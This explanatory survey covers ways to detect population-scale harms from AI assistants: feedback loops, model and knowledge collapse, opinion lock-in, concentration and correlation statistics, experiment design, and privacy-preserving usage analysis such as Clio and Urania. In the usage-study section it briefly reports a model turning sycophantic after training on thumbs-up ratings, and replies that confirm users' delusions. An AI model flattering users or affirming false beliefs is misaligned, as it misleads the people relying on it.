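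This result assumes that a high rank helps every item equally. If it doesn't, plain retraining can settle on the wrong order. When an item's quality contributes s to its clicks and its feedback strength is b, the stable prediction is s/(1 − b). A restaurant with a quality of 10 and no feedback gets a prediction of 10, while one with a quality of 8 and a feedback strength of 0.5 gets 16. A chain whose customers post a lot of photographs could therefore stay ahead of a better restaurant.

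Developers can also control strong feedback by penalizing large predictions, but this makes the predictions less accurate. At the clinic with the stronger reaction, a moderate penalty stops the swings, but the forecast settles at 22 minutes when the true wait is 33. Hardt acknowledges that retraining recovers the ranking of alternatives but not their absolute values. A ranking may be enough for a list of videos, but a patient needs to know the number of minutes. Even a perfect ranking doesn't prevent crowding, since ranking beaches by quality would still send everyone to the same one.

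### Models that learn from other models' text

A slower feedback loop runs through training data, because new models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. Researchers worry about model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety of the one before. Suppose a phrase appears on average once in a million sentences. A random sample of a million sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a model that learned only by counting phrases in that sample would never write the phrase, and neither would any later model trained only on that model's output.

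Fresh human text can prevent this. In Hardt's analysis, each new training set contains a share λ of text from the latest model, and the rest comes from a fixed human source. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from the human source by λ. Even if 90% of the text comes from the latest model (λ = 0.9), about a tenth of the original distance is left after 22 rounds.

The error still disappears eventually even if the share of human text shrinks slowly, from a half to a third to a quarter and so on. If the share halves every round, about 29% of the error remains forever.

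Keeping all the old generated text makes correction much slower. If a tenth of each round's additions is human text and the developer never discards anything, halving the remaining error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. If the developer keeps only the latest model's text alongside the human text, it takes about seven more rounds. The slowdown matters only if the first model had errors, because in this analysis a pool that starts with accurate human text stays accurate.

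Hardt assumes unlimited data in each round, which rules out losing rare phrases by chance. Hardt also assumes that the human source of text stays fixed, which is a larger problem. People who write with AI suggestions produce text closer to the model's, so some new human text is less independent of the model than it looks. That slows the correction that new human text provides, but doesn't stop it as long as people still contribute something of their own. The correction could fail if AI changed what people know and believe, because the human source itself would then change.

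### Knowledge collapse

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar that describes one way this could happen. People who solve a problem themselves often add to public knowledge. A programmer who spends an afternoon on an obscure bug, for example, may post the solution online. If an assistant solves the bug, the programmer saves the afternoon but posts nothing. As more people rely on assistants this way, public knowledge deteriorates, and the assistants' answers get worse because they depend on it.

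Each of those answers can be correct and useful. The programmer has no reason to refuse one, since posting a solution mostly benefits other people.

The collapse depends on how readily people stop investigating. According to *Cognitive Commons*, it remains unlikely if professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties keep them at it. For example, a doctor who has to document unusual cases will keep doing so however good the assistant becomes.

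A related argument starts from Rogers' paradox, a result about people who can either learn for themselves or copy others. Suppose that learning something has a benefit of 10 but takes effort equivalent to 4, for a net benefit of 6. Copying takes no effort and has a benefit of nearly 10 while most people still learn for themselves, but copied knowledge goes out of date as fewer people do so. People therefore switch to copying until its benefit also falls to 6, and on average everyone is as well off as before copying was possible. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) extends this to people who copy from models that themselves learn from model-written text. It also describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people can end up worse off than before AI. In work by Collins and colleagues, by contrast, the paradox disappears if people relearn things for themselves whenever a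 copied answer fails.

These are theoretical possibilities, and some of the evidence so far is against them. Wright and colleagues found that newer models mostly covered a wider range of claims than older ones. That range could still narrow later if the models rely on knowledge that people published before they had assistants.

### Opinion lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which an assistant learns people's beliefs and repeats them back. Each user makes noisy observations of some fact and consults the assistant, which combines everyone's beliefs. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they told it. They therefore count their own observations twice, and the assistant learns from their inflated confidence.

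Let λ₁ be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the assistant's. With N − 1 users, the group fails to converge on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

A group of 100 users crosses the threshold if both weights exceed 0.1. Above the threshold, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so early beliefs outweigh anything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so adding users doesn't necessarily cross the threshold.

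The theorem shows that the group will almost certainly miss the exact truth, but it doesn't show by how much. If many users began with independent errors, the errors could largely cancel out and the locked-in belief might be nearly right. A mistake that most early users shared would be much more dangerous. The model also assumes that nobody ever realizes the assistant is repeating what users told it.

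Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, including population decline and campaign finance, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But no new facts entered the discussion, and some of the convergence may reflect biases in the one model that played every part.

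Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a site that offered access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' own messages, using about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend in variety turned downward at all three model updates they could study.

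When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures suggested that model updates reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data also can't show that the updated models had learned from users whom earlier versions had influenced, which a feedback loop would require. And people may ask an assistant about fewer moral and political subjects without holding a narrower range of opinions about them.

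## Which aggregate statistics would reveal the harm?

Each form of population-scale harm calls for a different statistic, and a provider that tracked only one would miss the others.

| Form of harm | Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Herfindahl index H, or an effective number | H = Σ pᵢ²; effective number = 1/H or exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) |
| Small shift in one direction | Change in average lean since a reference period | x̄ₜ − x̄₀ |
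| Many people acting together | Correlation between users in the same hour | ρ = (NV/σ² − 1)/(N − 1) |
| Many people acting together | Load on one option | L = Npf/C |
| Feedback | Difference in outcomes between randomly assigned predictions | α₁ − α₀ |

### Concentration

The Herfindahl index adds up the squared shares of the options that an assistant recommends. As *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) explains for species, the index equals the chance that two randomly chosen recommendations match. Suppose an assistant sends 50% of diners to one restaurant, 20% to a second and 10% to each of three others. The index is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.32, and the effective number of restaurants is 1/0.32, or 3.1. The entropy formula gives 3.9 for the same shares. Squaring makes small shares tiny, so the index depends mostly on the favorites, and the entropy version is better at showing that minor options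 are disappearing.

Both statistics need a null distribution for comparison, which the studies of similar AI answers mostly lacked. Small samples look concentrated even when nothing is wrong. If someone draws ten products at random from 50 equally common brands, there is a 62% chance that at least one brand appears two or more times, making up at least 20% of the list. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) simulates 5,000 lists of ten in which every brand is equally likely, and 5,000 more in which brands are as unequal as in the ordinary market. Only concentration beyond that in the second set suggests that the recommender is adding to the market's existing concentration.

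Pooling different questions can also hide concentration. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 questions about products and services to three AI systems, five times each. In February, 204 of the questions had at least one brand that appeared in 80% or more of their answers. That count is somewhat inflated because 55 of the 250 questions themselves named one of the brands. Yet across all the questions about an industry, the ten brands that Żatuchin tracked appeared at fairly similar rates. A provider that looked only at industry totals could miss that nearly everyone who asks a particular question gets the same brand name.

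### Lean and drift

Suppose a grader scores each answer about a ballot measure from −1 (against) to 1 (in favor). The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the provider samples 10,000 answers a week. The weekly average then has a standard error (typical chance error) of 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005.

If the average rises by 0.002 a week, comparing each week with the one before will rarely raise an alarm, because the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 0.007. After 20 weeks the average has risen by 0.04, which is nearly six standard errors. The provider should therefore compare each week with a fixed reference period.

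A rise in the measured lean could also mean that users have started asking different questions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of medical AI should test separately for changes in the data and changes in the model's performance. A chat provider could do something similar by asking its model the same set of questions every week. If the lean grows in real conversations but not in answers to the fixed set, users are probably asking different questions.

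Measuring drift avoids some of the argument about what a neutral answer looks like, but it misses any lean that was there from the start.

### Correlation and load

A provider can measure correlation from how much an option's share varies from hour to hour. Suppose 1,000 people an hour ask which of two clinics to visit, and each clinic gets half of them on average. If the answers were independent, the first clinic's hourly share would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, but suppose it is actually 5. The variance of the share, V, is then 0.0025, and the variance of one person's choice, σ², is 0.25. The formula gives a correlation of only 0.009, yet the share varies as much as it would with 100 independent users.

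Some correlation between outputs is desirable or expected. Everyone should hear that a bridge has closed, and more people want breakfast at eight than at noon. The analyst therefore has to compare similar hours and allow for news that should change the advice. For decisions such as hiring, the ratio of the observed to the expected number of people rejected everywhere plays a similar role.

Whether a swing does harm depends on capacity. Load is Npf/C, where N is the number of people who ask, p the share sent to one option, f the fraction of those who go and C the number of places. Suppose 2,000 families ask about beaches one morning, and the assistant sends 5% of them to a beach with 40 parking spaces. If 60% of those families go, 60 cars arrive and the load is 1.5. If the assistant spread its recommendations evenly over 20 such beaches, they would look varied, with a Herfindahl index of only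 0.05, but every car park would be overfull. Similarly, in Kohli's simulated markets, provider concentration was a much worse guide to losses than an index that included market conditions.

The provider knows N and p for its own users, but usually doesn't know f or C. It also can't see how many people its competitors are sending to the same beach.

### From answers to actions

The harm lies in what people do, so a study has to link who received which answer to outcomes such as purchases, trades or votes. Statistics about outputs can't establish harm by themselves. Żatuchin's figures, for instance, don't show whether anyone bought the brands.

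Different organizations usually hold the records of AI conversations and of what people did afterward. For example, an AI company has the conversations, while a shop or broker has the transactions. Votes are secret, so researchers can only compare areas or survey voters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some developers publish anonymized usage statistics but that disclosure is limited overall.

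Without exposure data, growth in use can look like growing harm. If overcrowding incidents double while the number of people taking the advice triples, the rate per user has fallen by a third. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes this point and recommends surveys and provider data for harms too diffuse for anyone to report.

Averages can hide differences between groups even when exposure is known. In an example from *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a jump in session length may be healthy engagement among adults but a sign of emotional dependency among adolescents.

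### Finding a comparison

People who buy what an assistant recommends might have bought it anyway. A provider can estimate what would have happened by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group on the old response policy.

The provider can also release a new model to some regions before others. Suppose that by May, a restaurant chain's market share has risen from 40% to 46% in the regions that got the model in March, and from 41% to 43% in those that will get it in June. The model's estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. This assumes that market share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of regions, which is more believable if the provider chose the order at random.

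Service outages provide unplanned comparisons. Because an outage cuts off nearly all of an assistant's users at once, it can reveal effects users have on one another that a small holdout group would miss.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines trading during eight ChatGPT outages that occurred in American trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, or roughly 6% according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The decline appeared only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with fresh news. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that trading with ChatGPT's help made prices more informative in the long run, so their evidence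 that ChatGPT influences trading is not evidence of harm.

Trading volume alone can't show whether investors were trading alike. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked for similar trading by comparing each five-minute interval during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves) fell by 5.6%. Stocks also moved together less. The single pattern that best described the whole market explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns at normal times and 11.4% during outages.

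This is early evidence that ChatGPT makes prices move together, but there is weaker evidence that it causes herding. When there are fewer trades, some prices react late, which can make stocks look less related over five minutes. If ChatGPT were pushing retail investors to the same side of the market, their combined orders should have been less lopsided during outages, but He found no significant change. The balance of orders was steadier when ChatGPT was available, which He interprets as a sign that investors were making similar decisions. However, shared advice that changed from hour to hour should have made the balance swing more. The study has no data on individual accounts or what anyone asked ChatGPT.

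Showing a direct link would require matching the advice to the trades. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that came closer to doing this. Retail trades lined up with ChatGPT's sentiment, and the alignment almost vanished during ChatGPT outages.

An AI outage stops new advice, but people can still act on earlier advice. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages and disruptions at 30 AI providers and compared them with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. Programs already running traded as before. If traders had used AI to build those programs and the programs all shared a flaw, an outage wouldn't reveal it.

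Longer interruptions are rare. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that when Italy unexpectedly banned ChatGPT, analysts there issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Even a long ban doesn't recreate a world that never had the assistant. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that quitting social media may not undo habits formed while using it, and the same could be true of people who have relied on an assistant for years.

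### When users affect one another

In an ordinary A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version and compares them with the rest. Felton distinguishes the effect of changing one person's treatment from the effect of changing everyone's. Let Yᵢ(a, b) be the outcome for person i when that person gets policy a and everybody else gets policy b. The two effects, averaged over all people, are

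local effect = average of Yᵢ(new, old) − Yᵢ(old, old)

global effect = average of Yᵢ(new, new) − Yᵢ(old, old)

An A/B test on a small share of users estimates roughly the local effect. The policy that sends everyone to the first clinic has a local effect of zero on the chance of being turned away, but a global effect of 40 percentage points.

Tests can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose two similar holiday apartments each get 10 bookings, and a website raises its fee on one of them. That apartment loses 2 guests, one of whom books the other apartment. The test shows 8 bookings against 11, a difference of 3. If the website raised the fee on both, nobody would gain by switching, and each apartment would lose only the one guest who won't pay the higher price.

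In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured how much listings interfered with one another in an Airbnb fee experiment. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search session. In a quarter of the groups they randomized fees listing by listing, and in the rest they gave every listing in a group the same treatment. They estimate that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect measured by randomizing listing by listing.

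The control group can change in less obvious ways. The video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) has one recommender that learns from all users' viewing, so a change in what treated users watch can alter what the control group sees. A chat provider that trains on feedback from all its users could have the same problem.

An AI company could adapt Airbnb's approach by giving everyone in a town or region the same policy. Felton suggests such trials for studying widespread access to generative AI. They work less well if people cross the boundaries, for example to visit a clinic in the next town, and they can't easily measure changes in national media. A stock exchange can't be divided into towns, so the company could instead switch everyone between policies on randomly chosen days, though any effect that lasted longer than a day would make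 the policies harder to compare.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose half of users choose a certain option and a provider wants to detect a rise to 51%. With independent users, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.4999/0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group. Detecting a half-point shift would take four times as many.

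Randomizing whole towns multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users per town and ρ is the correlation between users in the same town. With 1,000 users per town and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, so each group needs about 431,000 users in 431 towns. With 10,000 users per town, each group still needs about 396 towns, because more users in the same town add little new information.

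A country with 40 regions, 20 in each group, could reliably detect only shifts of about 4.5 points or more at that correlation, however many users each region had. Measuring the regions before the release as well can make smaller shifts detectable, because it allows the analysis to remove lasting differences between regions.

A second Airbnb experiment, on the prices it suggests to hosts, had this limit too. Bookings fell significantly when Airbnb randomized by listing, but the drop was smaller and not significant when it randomized by group. Holtz and colleagues estimated that interference accounted for 54% of the drop measured by listing, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason the two results differed. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) also simulated a marketplace, where randomizing by group reduced the bias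 by up to 62% but made the estimates much noisier.

### Testing for feedback

Researchers can test whether predictions change outcomes by assigning the predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl's *Actions Have Consequences* describes a method that gives each case one of two predictions with equal odds, then compares the two groups' outcomes using a standard test, usually chi-squared. Randomizing matters because a useful model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

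If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, the paper estimates the number of cases needed per group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²]/[2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For 50% and 51%, this formula gives about 19,200, half the earlier figure, because the result is the sample size at which the expected difference only just reaches significance. A test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time, so anyone planning one should roughly double the number.

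Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, center or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position significantly affected clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. With samples of 100,000, the method detected the men's effect 52% of the time and raised an alarm for the women's section 1.6% of the time. The men's effect was hard to detect because it was very small and clicks were rare.

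The method can miss effects that are opposite for different people, since they cancel in the totals. It is also slow if outcomes take a long time to appear. Giving patients random prognoses would be unethical, but random assignment is easier to justify when either answer would pass review. For example, a provider could randomly call a restaurant "popular" or "well reviewed", if both are true, and see whether bookings differ, though this would not measure crowding.

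### False alarms and thresholds

A provider that tests 20 unrelated statistics at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. The analyst chooses q, the highest acceptable average share of false alarms among flagged results. The analyst then sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and flags the results with the k smallest p-values. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false alarms at or below q.

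Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6. With q at 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three. Without correction, a cutoff of 0.05 for each test would have flagged four. Żatuchin used this procedure to find pairs of brands that appeared together unusually often or rarely, and required each result to have the same direction in both halves of the data.

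With very large samples, almost any update will produce statistically significant changes. If each group has ten million independent users, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point is more than four standard errors. An alarm should therefore require a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance.

Somebody has to choose that size. For the beach, it depends mostly on the number of parking spaces, but no such number exists for the lean of a political answer. In an earlier version of the brand study, Żatuchin set the cut-off for high concentration by personal judgment. The second round of data used new criteria, fixed before any results about brands were calculated, which at least prevents a researcher from choosing a threshold to suit the findings.

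Providers are best placed to calculate most of these statistics, but they have a commercial interest in lenient thresholds. Financial regulators could set their own thresholds, though they have little data so far. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports a survey in which fewer than half of the responding authorities collected AI monitoring data annually, and none did so more often. Only a few collected data on AI-related market correlations. The FSB suggested only indirect indicators of these correlations, such as how many firms use the same model.

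*The Watchtower Imperative* proposes that financially independent evaluators monitor AI after release and report to regulators. Its escalation rule would need to change to cover population-scale harms, because it prioritizes the severity of incidents over their number. Many minor incidents may not trigger a report, even though one grave incident does.

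## Can usage be measured without reading conversations?

A provider can measure how people use its assistant without any employee reading their conversations, by having a second model read them and report only totals and summaries. This works well for patterns that involve many people but badly for patterns that involve few.

### How Clio works

Anthropic's system Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe, looks for patterns that nobody has specified in advance.

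1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its language and topic. It describes the topic in a short summary, with instructions to omit private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
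5. A model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. "Private" here includes details that would identify a small organization, such as a business with 15 people.

Analysts then browse the clusters in a hierarchy. Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 made-up conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

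Anthropic has used Clio to find patterns that reviewing outputs one at a time would miss. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. In such investigations, Anthropic turns off the size limits and the audit, and authorized staff can trace a cluster to specific accounts and read flagged conversations.

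The same method could in principle show that Claude sends everyone to one clinic, but Clio's prompts tell the model to leave out proper nouns for privacy, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Urania*. A summary might therefore say that the user wanted a clinic and got a recommendation, without naming the clinic. To measure concentration, an analyst would have to ask a narrower question, such as which of ten listed clinics the reply named, and count the answers.

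### From filters to a guarantee

Clio protects people's privacy with layers of filtering, each meant to catch private details that the previous one missed. In Anthropic's audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final clusters. However, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) reports that cluster summaries leaked private details in tests on made-up conversations. Filtering also depends on a model's ability to recognize what is private, and that ability can change from one version to the next.

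Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results, whatever that person wrote. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also includes a certain person. A method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E]

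Some versions also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, on the right-hand side. With ε at 1, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the person's data as without it. An outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbor's data are included can be at most 73% sure after seeing the statistics. The limit would be 52.5% with ε at 0.1 and 99.3% with ε at 5. These limits hold even if the outsider knows everybody else's data.

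The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. Suppose a provider wants to publish how many users asked about debt last month, and each user adds at most one to the count. With ε at 1, it can add noise x with probability density

½e^(−|x|)

Noise of a given size is e times less likely than noise one unit closer to zero, so adding one person to the count changes the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 for ε = 1.

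An error of 1.4 is trivial in a count across a million users, because if each user had an even chance of asking about debt, chance alone would give the count a standard deviation of 500. The same noise can badly distort the count for a group of ten. If five of them asked about debt, the published figure would be off by more than two about 14% of the time.

Publishing more statistics weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. A provider that published such a count every day for a year, with a total ε of 1, could use an ε of only 1/365 for each day's count. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 516, which is small relative to a country's count but too large for a village's count to be useful.

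Differential privacy also has limits that adding more noise does not fix. The statistics can still reveal that many people in a town are in debt, and the provider still holds the original conversations.

### How Urania works

Google's Urania produces summaries like Clio's, but with differential privacy from start to finish.

1. A model summarizes each conversation, and software turns the summaries into embeddings.
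2. A noisy clustering method chooses the centers of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common.
5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

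The model in the last step never receives any conversations, so it can't copy a phone number from one. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well any model follows instructions.

The noise removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues found that Urania captured 72% of the topics from a simplified version of Clio when ε totaled 17 across all the steps, but only 8% when it totaled 5. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even an ε of 5 is a weak formal privacy guarantee, although an outsider will usually learn much less than the worst case allows.

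Clio and Urania are poor at detecting the loss of a minority's style or interests because rare topics are the most likely to disappear from their results. Clio drops small clusters, and Urania's noise can hide them. But a million people receiving the same recommendation would be easy to detect under either kind of privacy protection, if someone counted recommendations.

### Correlation from totals

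A provider can also measure the correlation between users' choices without comparing any two users directly. Give each user i a score zᵢ, on a scale where the scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The square of their sum contains each score multiplied by itself and by every other score. Therefore

(Σ zᵢ)² − Σ zᵢ² = Σ zᵢzⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j

There are N(N − 1) such pairs, counting both orders. Dividing by that number and averaging over many occasions gives the average correlation. The calculation uses only the sum of the scores, the sum of their squares and the number of users.

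This gives the same correlation as before, 0.009, for the 1,000 people an hour who choose between two clinics. Score the first clinic as 1 and the second as −1. If 550 people go to the first clinic, the scores add up to 100, which squares to 10,000. Subtracting the sum of squares, 1,000, leaves 9,000 across 999,000 ordered pairs, or 0.009 per pair. One lopsided hour could be luck, so the squared sum has to average 10,000 over many hours to show this correlation. If people chose independently, it would average 1,000.

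Kohli applies this to AI wealth advisers. Each platform rescales its clients' trades in this way and reports only their sum, S. The effective number of independent clients is then N² divided by the average of S². In the clinic example, that is 1,000,000/10,000, or 100.

To protect privacy, the platforms add noise to each S before releasing it, and the analyst subtracts the noise's known variance from the average of S². The noise matters less as the number of clients grows, because correlated trades make S² grow roughly with N² while the noise stays the same size. In Kohli's simulation, with 100,000 clients and an ε of 0.5 for five years of daily totals, the noise changed the estimated effective number by a median of 0.2%. The noise would matter more if the trades were nearly independent, because S would then be small.

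Noise causes more problems when someone must act on a single day's figure. Kohli also used noisy totals to test the limit on agents' daily trading. With 100,000 clients and the same ε, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days, but it caused no extra triggers with a million clients.

### Pooling totals across companies

Companies can use a method called secure aggregation to add up their totals without showing them to one another. Suppose three companies' assistants send 4,000, 3,500 and 2,500 people to a clinic with 6,000 places. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own.

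| Company | True total | Secret numbers | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | +700 − 1,300 | 3,400 |
| B | 3,500 | −700 + 250 | 3,050 |
| C | 2,500 | −250 + 1,300 | 3,550 |

The reported totals add up to the correct figure, 10,000, because the secret numbers cancel out. In practice, the secret numbers are so large that a reported total reveals nothing about the true one.

Pooling data across providers would reveal overcrowding that no provider can detect from its own users. It also measures correlation better, because the square of the combined sum includes pairs of people who use different companies' assistants.

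Secure aggregation also has weaknesses. If only two companies took part, each could subtract its own total from the combined total and learn the other's. A company could also report a false total, and the secret numbers would make the lie harder to detect. The companies would have to agree beforehand on what to count. Kohli has tested the statistics only in simulation, and assumes that the companies carry out the aggregation correctly.

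### What the usage studies found

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used a model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations into 24 categories chosen in advance. Software removed personal details before the model processed the messages. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

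That proportion matters for homogenization, because earlier studies found that AI makes work more alike mainly when it supplies the ideas. Much of the writing on ChatGPT may therefore be less worrying, although editing can still remove a writer's style. The figures come from 2024 and 2025, and people's habits may have changed since.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio's methods on both the requests and the replies in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. A model rated the severity of each.

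Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A typical example is a reply that confirms a user's delusion. A reviewer should fail such a reply, so these cases are mostly rare failures that add up across many users. Milder cases, such as regularly asking Claude what to do about a relationship, are closer to population-scale harms. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1% on software.

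Two other findings required comparing many conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but it could reflect a change in who submits ratings. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, where training on thumbs-up ratings probably made the model more sycophantic.

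The study also found people asking Claude for word-for-word romantic messages and apparently sending them. Each message may be harmless, but the study didn't measure how much the messages varied, so it leaves open whether thousands of people are sending much the same one.

Google applied Urania to images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 where people created or edited pictures. The researchers did not look at any images or individual prompts. They found many uses besides viral trends, including logos, floor plans and chemistry diagrams. Habits also differed by country. In Bangladesh, 35% of conversations involved changing someone's clothes, the highest share of any country.

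The total ε was at most 0.04, far stricter than in Urania's original tests. Random sampling makes such a low figure easier to reach, because an outsider can't tell whether a given conversation was in the sample. If each conversation has a probability q of being in it, the overall value is

ln[1 + q(e^ε − 1)]

An analysis with an ε of 1.6 on a 1% sample therefore has an overall ε of about 0.04. But this guarantee covers only a single conversation. For someone with 100 conversations, the limit would be 100 times as high, or about 4.

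The image study comes close to measuring variety. Tucker-Ray and colleagues rank the artists that people mentioned most, with Rembrandt, Dalí and Goya at the top, but they don't publish the counts needed to calculate an effective number of artists. The study also covers what people requested, so it can't show whether Gemini's pictures looked alike.

### What the logs leave out

A provider's logs don't show what people do after a conversation ends, so Sharma and colleagues could identify people who had acted on distorted beliefs only if they mentioned it in the chat, which happened in 0.048% of conversations. Many others may have acted on such beliefs without returning to mention it. Privacy rules also limited the study to single transcripts, so the researchers couldn't track one person's growing reliance on Claude over several months.

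The logs also omit what other companies' assistants said, and the published studies leave out many of a company's own users. OpenAI excluded business accounts, people who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. If an assistant influences a market mainly through business products, a study of consumer chats will miss most of that influence.

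Choosing categories is also difficult. Categories fixed in advance let researchers track a known risk over time, but they miss whatever nobody thought to include. Categories discovered from the data can reveal unexpected patterns but tend to miss rare ones. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) add in *SHIP* that cluster summaries don't show how features combine. For example, a summary may show that people often ask about headaches and that the assistant often suggests scans, but not how often it suggests a scan for a headache.

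SHIP, which Chen and colleagues developed largely at Google, starts from the questions analysts want to answer. It finds categories in the data, has a model suggest others that the noise may have removed, and produces a table of artificial records that preserves how features combine. On public chatbot conversations, answers based on these tables were right 12.7 percentage points more often than those based on the best alternative. If the table had columns for the question, the recommendation and the hour, an analyst could in principle use it to estimate concentration and correlation.

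The company still decides whether to ask those questions and what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that providers have competitive reasons to withhold usage data, even when publishing it would serve the public. A company that found its assistant favoring one political party would have even stronger reasons to withhold that finding.

### Access for outsiders

Researchers can avoid depending on the company by asking users to donate their data. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, and analyzed those of 1,057 users. Of these, 212 users in India also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Records like these can show how one person used several services over time, which a single company's chat logs can't.

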